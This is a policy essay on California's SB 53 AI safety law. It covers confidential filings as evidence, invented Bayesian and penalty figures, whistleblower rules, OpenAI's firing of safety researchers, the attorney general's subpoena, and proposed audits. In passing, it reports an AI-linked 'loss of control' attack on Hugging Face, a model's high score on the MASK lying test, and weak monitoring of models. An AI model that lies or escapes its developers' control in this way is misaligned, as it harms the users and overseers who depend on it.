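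A state appeals court dealt with a similar conflict in *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000). Stuart Marylander was a former officer of a nonprofit that had bought two hospitals and then defaulted on a state-insured loan. He was defending himself against claims of misrepresentation and wanted memos that state officials had written to the governor or a cabinet secretary, apparently about the nonprofit's finances. The state agency refused because correspondence with the governor is exempt from public records requests. The court held that the exemption did not create an absolute privilege. It reasoned that a litigant has a stronger claim than a member of the public, who may have nothing more than "idle curiosity". It ordered the trial court to weigh Marylander's need for the memos against the public interest in keeping them confidential.

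The weighing test comes from the state's privilege for official information, which covers information that a public employee acquires in confidence. But *Evidence Code section 1040*, as published by Public.Law, also lets the state refuse to disclose such information if a statute forbids disclosure. Cal OES might argue that SB 53 forbids disclosure of internal-use summaries, since the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

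A litigant could reply that California's legislature has written a firmer prohibition elsewhere. The Unemployment Insurance Code, as quoted by the Supreme Court of California, says that information employers send to the state is neither open to the public "nor admissible in evidence". SB 53 has no such clause. The argument for an absolute privilege is even weaker for incident reports, because Cal OES may share them with the legislature and other agencies. A court would therefore probably weigh the interests on both sides, though none appears to have ruled on an SB 53 filing.

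A litigant might do better to ask the company for records than to ask Cal OES, which has only a summary. The company has the full assessment, the test logs and the messages about the schedule, along with any unredacted framework text it must keep for five years. It could ask the judge to limit who sees its trade secrets, but the state's privilege would not cover records the company had never sent to the state.

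### An invented example of what a clean report is worth

A judge can admit a report as evidence without believing it. The ban on false statements makes a report more credible only to the extent that the ban changes what companies write.

Suppose a company has to state in its report whether it cut its testing to meet a launch date, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it did. In a clean report, the company denies the cut. Any other report reads as an admission. Some companies that made no such cut will still seem to admit one, perhaps because they shortened their tests for a different reason. The percentages here are invented.

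If lying carries little risk, a clean report might appear 90% of the time after a cut and 95% of the time otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a cut after a clean report:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935 ≈ 29%

The reader has learned almost nothing, because nearly every company files a clean report whatever it did. Now suppose fear of liability reduces the 90% to 50%. A clean report then lowers the chance of a cut from 30% to about 18%, and an admission raises it to about 81%:

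(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of fear.

| Companies that file a clean report after a cut | Chance of a cut after a clean report | Chance of a cut after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 46% |
| 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 10% | 4% | 89% |

A weak deterrent adds very little to the weight of clean reports as evidence. Even when half of the companies that cut their testing admit it, almost one clean report in five is false.

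These gains also depend on companies having to address testing time in their reports, which SB 53 does not require. Suppose that, when companies can leave the subject out, 20% of those that cut testing time deny it, 10% admit it and 70% don't mention testing time. Of those that made no cut, 35% say so, 5% seem to admit one and 60% don't mention testing time. A denial would still lower the chance of a cut from 30% to about 20%. But 63% of all reports wouldn't mention testing time, and such a report would raise the chance only to 33%.

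A clean report can also be wrong without anyone lying. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But staff under that pressure could sincerely reach a convenient conclusion, and fear of liability would do little to correct it, because SB 53 exempts statements that are sincere and reasonable.

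### Whether the penalty is large enough

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about 17.5 hours. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

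How well the penalty deters lying also depends on what a company gains by it. Suppose a false report lets a company avoid a one-week delay that would cost it 1% of a week's revenue, and there is a 10% chance that the state discovers the lie and wins the maximum penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000. A company with $500 million in revenue would gain about $96,000, so the penalty roughly cancels the gain. A company with Anthropic's revenue would gain about $13 million, or 130 times the expected penalty. These assumptions are invented too, but they show that the penalty becomes less of a deterrent as companies grow.

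Repeated violations would raise the total. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists false statements separately from failing to follow a framework, so a company that skipped promised tests and then reported running them might face two penalties. Nolan reported that fines could run into the millions depending on a violation's severity and duration. The code section mentions severity but not duration, and it doesn't provide for a daily fine. Reaching 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter would take 170 maximum penalties.

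California's false-advertising law has a far lower maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. But the attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys can all enforce that law. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and that office also has many other laws to enforce.

Damage to its reputation could cost a company much more than the penalty. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that Anthropic's offering valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, so a 1% fall in its share price would erase over $14 billion. OpenAI has also confidentially filed to sell shares and has indicated that the sale will probably take place in 2027. A false safety claim could lower a company's share price and lead to investor lawsuits.

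However, honest admissions can hurt a company's reputation too. A company that admits it rushed its tests may lose customers the same day, when it could have lied and lost them only if somebody found out. Concern for reputation therefore encourages honesty mainly where lies are likely to be discovered. Staff who work on critical safety risks are the most likely to expose a lie, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report violations, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains.

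Other lawsuits have a similar mixed effect. OpenAI faces suits over delusions and suicides, and Florida's attorney general sued it in June 2026 for allegedly releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). Plaintiffs could use OpenAI's filings against it if they were relevant, although a report on cyberattacks may have little to do with a suicide. A company that expects this has more reason to avoid false statements, but also more reason to avoid truthful admissions that could help a plaintiff win damages.

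For the largest developers, the effect of the SB 53 penalty alone is probably closer to the table's 80% row than its 50% row. Investor lawsuits and the risk of exposure could strengthen that effect considerably, but they would apply to many false statements even without SB 53's ban.

### The objection that the rule rewards vagueness

A ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say less. A developer that gives no interviews about catastrophic risk and keeps its filings general is unlikely to violate the ban, even if its testing is poor. A careful developer that publishes exact dates and test counts takes on more legal risk, because it might get one wrong. Its lawyers may decide that the extra detail isn't worth the risk, and the public would then know less than it did before the law.

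Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, gives an example of vague drafting. She describes Anthropic's binding compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic presents the tiers as a way to evaluate what its models can do. The false-statement rule is probably not the main reason for the difference, since it applies to both documents. The duty to comply applies to the framework, which gives a company more reason to be vague in its promises than in its descriptions.

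The ban hasn't stopped companies from publishing detailed and unflattering documents, such as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's August risk report, which both appeared after it took effect. These documents might have been franker without the ban, though its good-faith exception makes that less likely.

Defenders of the rule can also reply that California's section 22757.12 limits how much a company can leave out, because it requires companies to cover certain topics. A large developer can't avoid the risk of making a false statement by omitting its test results, because the omission would also be a violation.

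The ban adds a fair amount of weight to a filing as evidence about test results, but little as evidence about resources. If a model reached one of the company's danger thresholds during an assessment, the company has to disclose that or risk a penalty. If the testers had four days instead of two weeks, the company can usually leave that out, unless its framework promised two weeks.

### Which statements deserve the most weight

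Specific facts that someone else can check deserve the most weight, and the ban probably adds most to them. If a company gives the dates when outside testers had access to a model, the testers can contradict it, and the state could prove the claim false without arguing over opinions.

Readers can spot a problem from a published number even when the company disputes what the number means. xAI's framework of August 2025 already had the 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. Gallagher writes that a week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Readers could compare the score with the limit whether or not they accepted that answer.

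Some specific claims can be checked only against the company's records. In February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. The timing does not prove this, but the spokesperson's claim was specific enough that Google's records could settle it. Google also said that additional evaluations "confirm that the model was safe to launch", which would be much harder to disprove.

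Admissions against a company's interest come next. They are credible even without the ban, because companies rarely invent facts that make them look bad. They rank below checkable facts because they often omit amounts and can serve some other interest. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and "require meaningful compute", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Investors might not welcome those costs, but OpenAI had reason to advertise them while it was asking California for stricter rules. An admission with a figure, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, deserves more weight than a flattering figure or a vague admission.

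Claims of compliance are weaker evidence because their meaning depends on the company's own rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process", which reveals little to anyone who doesn't know what that process required. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a model with high cyber capability. Only a later note disclosed that its framework could be read as requiring more.

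General assurances deserve almost no weight. Barmann quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying, after California sued, "We take misalignment seriously." Nearly any developer could say that, just as nearly any could say Birch's "We test rigorously."

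## Outside checks on what companies file

Some claims that are hard to judge from a filing would be easy to check against the company's records. The table shows how this might work for Birch, the invented company that cut testing of its latest model from two weeks to four days.

| Sentence in a Birch filing | Internal record to compare it with | What the record could add |
|---|---|---|
| "We completed all required evaluations." | Test logs | When the tests began and ended, and how many times Birch ran each one |
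| "Two outside organizations tested the model before its release." | Access records and emails with the testers | How many days they had, and whether they asked for more |
| "The committee reviews the test results before each release." | Committee minutes and the launch calendar | Whether Birch had announced the launch before the committee met |
| "We judged the risk from our own use of the model to be low." | Drafts of the assessment | Whether staff had warned about a missing monitor |

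Logs and calendars would show what Birch gave up, but often not why. Staff messages and budget requests are more likely to contain the reasons. If the head of testing asked for ten more days and a manager replied that the launch date was fixed, that exchange would be almost enough on its own to document a safety resource trade-off.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to write down its reasons or to keep test logs or messages, so an investigator who arrives a year after a release can read only what the company kept. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article about a federal AI bill, that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

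### What employees may report

Employees can know about a trade-off without requesting any records. SB 53 added a section to California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, that protects "covered employees" of frontier developers from retaliation. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research group LawAI thinks the term probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but warns that a court could limit it to a few members of a safety team.

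A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the company has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and false statements

A covered employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if they report a violation of any law, including SB 53, to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. Neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

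Suppose a tester at Birch wants to report the four-day tests. If Birch's framework promised two weeks of testing, or if Birch falsely claimed to have tested for catastrophic risks for two weeks, then Birch violated SB 53 and any employee may report the violation. But if the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the tester might have to show reasonable cause to believe that the cut created a substantial danger of a catastrophe. That is difficult when the evidence would have come from the tests Birch didn't run. A vague framework therefore protects a company from its employees' reports as well as from regulators.

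Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. A complaint about rushed tests could therefore reach the board even if the managers who set the launch date would rather it didn't. LawAI cautions that companies could probably work out who had complained, especially if only a small group can use the channel.

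The law gives an employee who sues over retaliation an advantage. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The state's own penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

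Contractors and outside evaluators have no comparable protection, according to LawAI. This matters for evidence about testing time, because outside testers know exactly how many days they had. It can also be unclear which companies the section covers. LawAI wrote that, as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. Staff at other companies might have needed to know how much computing power their employer had used to tell whether SB 53 protected them.

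Critics blame some of these limits on late amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI, however, considers the provisions a partial success, mainly because employees can now report a company for making misleading statements about its framework or failing to report an incident.

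### The dismissals at OpenAI

Legal protection is useful only if employees are willing to speak. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three published an open letter a week later.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

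The researchers disputed this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests".

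Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an outside evaluator accurate information. The public evidence doesn't show how serious any breach was, or that the three had tried to expose a safety resource trade-off.

In any case, SB 53 might not have helped the three people OpenAI dismissed. Its whistleblower section does not list METR among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who gives METR evidence of a violation has no clear protection, even if the company hired METR to investigate. The section could apply if one of the three had also reported a danger or violation to a superior and OpenAI had dismissed that person partly for doing so. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway for how they handled information.

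The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody appears to have surveyed the colleagues. But their claim is plausible whichever account is correct, because employees who are unsure what they may disclose have reason to say less than they are allowed to. A tester who used to tell METR that a deadline was too tight may now check with a lawyer first, or say nothing.

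Former employees have less to lose by speaking openly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who used to lead Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, recalling that colleagues described themselves as "underwater, swamped, drowning, fighting fires, constantly sprinting". Anthropic's filings contain nothing so direct about workload. Still, people at many fast-growing companies talk this way. Sharma's description doesn't identify a test that Anthropic shortened or a safeguard it postponed, so an investigator would need records to find one.

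### What OpenAI gave the attorney general

Attorney General Rob Bonta can demand records without waiting for an employee to come forward. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation covered incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Bonta wanted detailed information about every loss of control the company knew of, and he alleges that it refused to provide that information.

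In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta describes the few dozen redacted messages OpenAI handed over as "external communications" with general descriptions of selected incidents. If this is accurate, they were the wrong kind of record for finding a trade-off, because a company is unlikely to tell an outsider that it left a monitor off to save computing power. He could have obtained the other material he lists, public information and blog posts, without a subpoena.

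This is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. The September subpoena came only about seven weeks before the lawsuit. Companies often argue over the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in batches. OpenAI could also have had legitimate reasons to redact some messages, such as protecting another company's security. But Bonta's experience suggests that even the official who enforces SB 53 cannot quickly verify a company's public statements.

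The lawsuit should help him because he can now use discovery, and a judge can penalize OpenAI if it refuses to hand over documents. Budgets, staffing requests and launch schedules would be relevant to his claim that OpenAI put growth before safety. The public might still not see them if the judge protects them as trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before a trial.

Investigations also tend to begin after something has gone wrong. Bonta opened his after Hugging Face announced a break-in. A company that halves its testing time but has no accident may never receive a subpoena, although it made the same trade-off as an unlucky competitor.

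### California's voluntary audits

An auditor could look for trade-offs before an accident. Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, has the state's Government Operations Agency approve "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to set the criteria by January 1, 2028. Newsom has since ordered agencies to move faster, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives the new deadline as May 1, 2027.

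An audit under SB 813 would probably focus on compliance, because the act defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If Birch had promised two weeks of tests in its framework, an auditor with the logs would quickly find the violation. But if Birch had promised only "appropriate" tests, the auditor might learn about the four days and still conclude that the company had complied. Birch could ask for a broader review that covered staffing and schedules, but a company that had cut both would have little reason to pay for one.

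The public would learn little from these audits. Each approved organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, governance and funding, but it need not describe what it found at any company. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives companies a reason to get audited and to choose an auditor likely to approve.

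Under AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, only people and firms on a state registry may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law from January 1, 2029. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The act would make compliance audits more trustworthy, but it doesn't expand them to include resources, so they would reveal no more about budgets.

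Legislators also relaxed the independence rules before passing AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final act bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. It still bans audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

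Payment is another source of pressure. SB 813 allows an auditor to accept market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. Auditors in other industries are paid this way too, but frontier AI has very few potential clients, and losing one could seriously hurt an auditor. Hashim and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement in November calling Anthropic unsafe, claimed that many AI safety groups agreed with it but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or funding. He didn't name the groups, and as a signatory he has an interest in suggesting that support was wider than it looked.

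### Mandatory audits in Illinois and the California proposals

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois audits will therefore probably test mostly whether a company kept the commitments in its framework. An auditor would need test logs for that and might notice a shortened schedule, but would have no obvious reason to report it unless it broke a commitment.

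Annual audits also happen late. If a company shortens a model's tests in January and the auditor comes in December, customers will have used the model for most of a year. The auditor may examine only a sample of releases. If a company releases 12 models in a year and shortens the tests for one, an auditor who checks three at random has a 25% chance of picking the one with shortened tests.

On November 18, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that could largely solve the timing problem. It had consulted four outside experts and Cal OES. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposed that:

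- the state, instead of each company, should set baseline safety standards
- companies should undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment
- the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors

Companies would also have to report more safety incidents. Verifiers who followed a model from training to release would be in a good position to see when tests started and stopped, and what else needed the same chips. Whether they could report this would depend on the standards. If a state standard required at least 20 days for outside tests, a four-day test would violate it, and checking compliance would mean checking how long tests lasted. None of the main recommendations concerns safety budgets or headcounts.

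Hashim and colleagues suggest that legislators could, for example, limit the share of computing power a company uses for research and development. To enforce such a limit, the state would need to know how each company divides its chips, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to disclose. The limit might therefore reveal more about computing power than any audit. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect.

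Lawmakers had the Assure Act ready by early December. The bill would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). State officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

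An auditor inside the company could learn of a shortened test while there was still time to extend it, which would be much better than reading about it in a system card. But to learn why the test was shortened, the auditor would need access to release meetings and staff messages. The auditor would also need permission to tell someone outside the company. An auditor whose only task was to check compliance could work alongside the testing team for months and have nothing to report about the team's size.

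Federal officials may bring auditors in sooner. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Auditors would find resources easier to check than most other safety questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, warns in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know about an AI system. Counting the days that testers had access to a model doesn't require such tests. California's lawmakers could add this count to an audit without creating much extra work, even while experts disagree about how to test for deception.

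### The Carnegie report and its critics

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case that SB 53 already produces useful evidence. It starts from the dilemma that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, following the "trust but verify" approach that Newsom's working group proposed in 2025.

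On this view, even a thin filing can be useful, because legislators can see what companies leave out and officials can ask for more detail next time. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that early decisions about how to apply the act, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

They write that, even with SB 53, California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face supports the second point, because Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

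Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the subject. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, which receives the confidential filings, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, which has to produce them. Two other writers joined Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI. The report discloses all of these moves and says the contributors finished their work on it beforehand. Cuéllar's earlier role helping lead Newsom's working group is probably a better reason for caution, because it meant he was partly assessing his own idea. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the report's call for more detailed frameworks would create more work for Anthropic.

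Critics doubt that the act provides for verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely support this. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's public documents and took its complaints to the press, and Bonta started investigating after a widely known attack.

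Others object to relying on documents that companies write about themselves. Moses, who was surveying state AI policy to decide how to get involved, argues that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, and wants the law to force developers to accept more independent evaluators. He offers no systematic comparison to show that this happens consistently, though METR's review of Anthropic's August report did find that withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

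Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. Such standards would address who does the checking but would not by themselves change what a company has to promise. Those promises determine how much an employee can report, a prosecutor can prove or a compliance auditor can find. A framework that promised 20 days of outside testing would make all three checks much stronger. Companies have little reason to make that promise voluntarily, so the critics have the better argument on resources unless California starts setting some of the terms.
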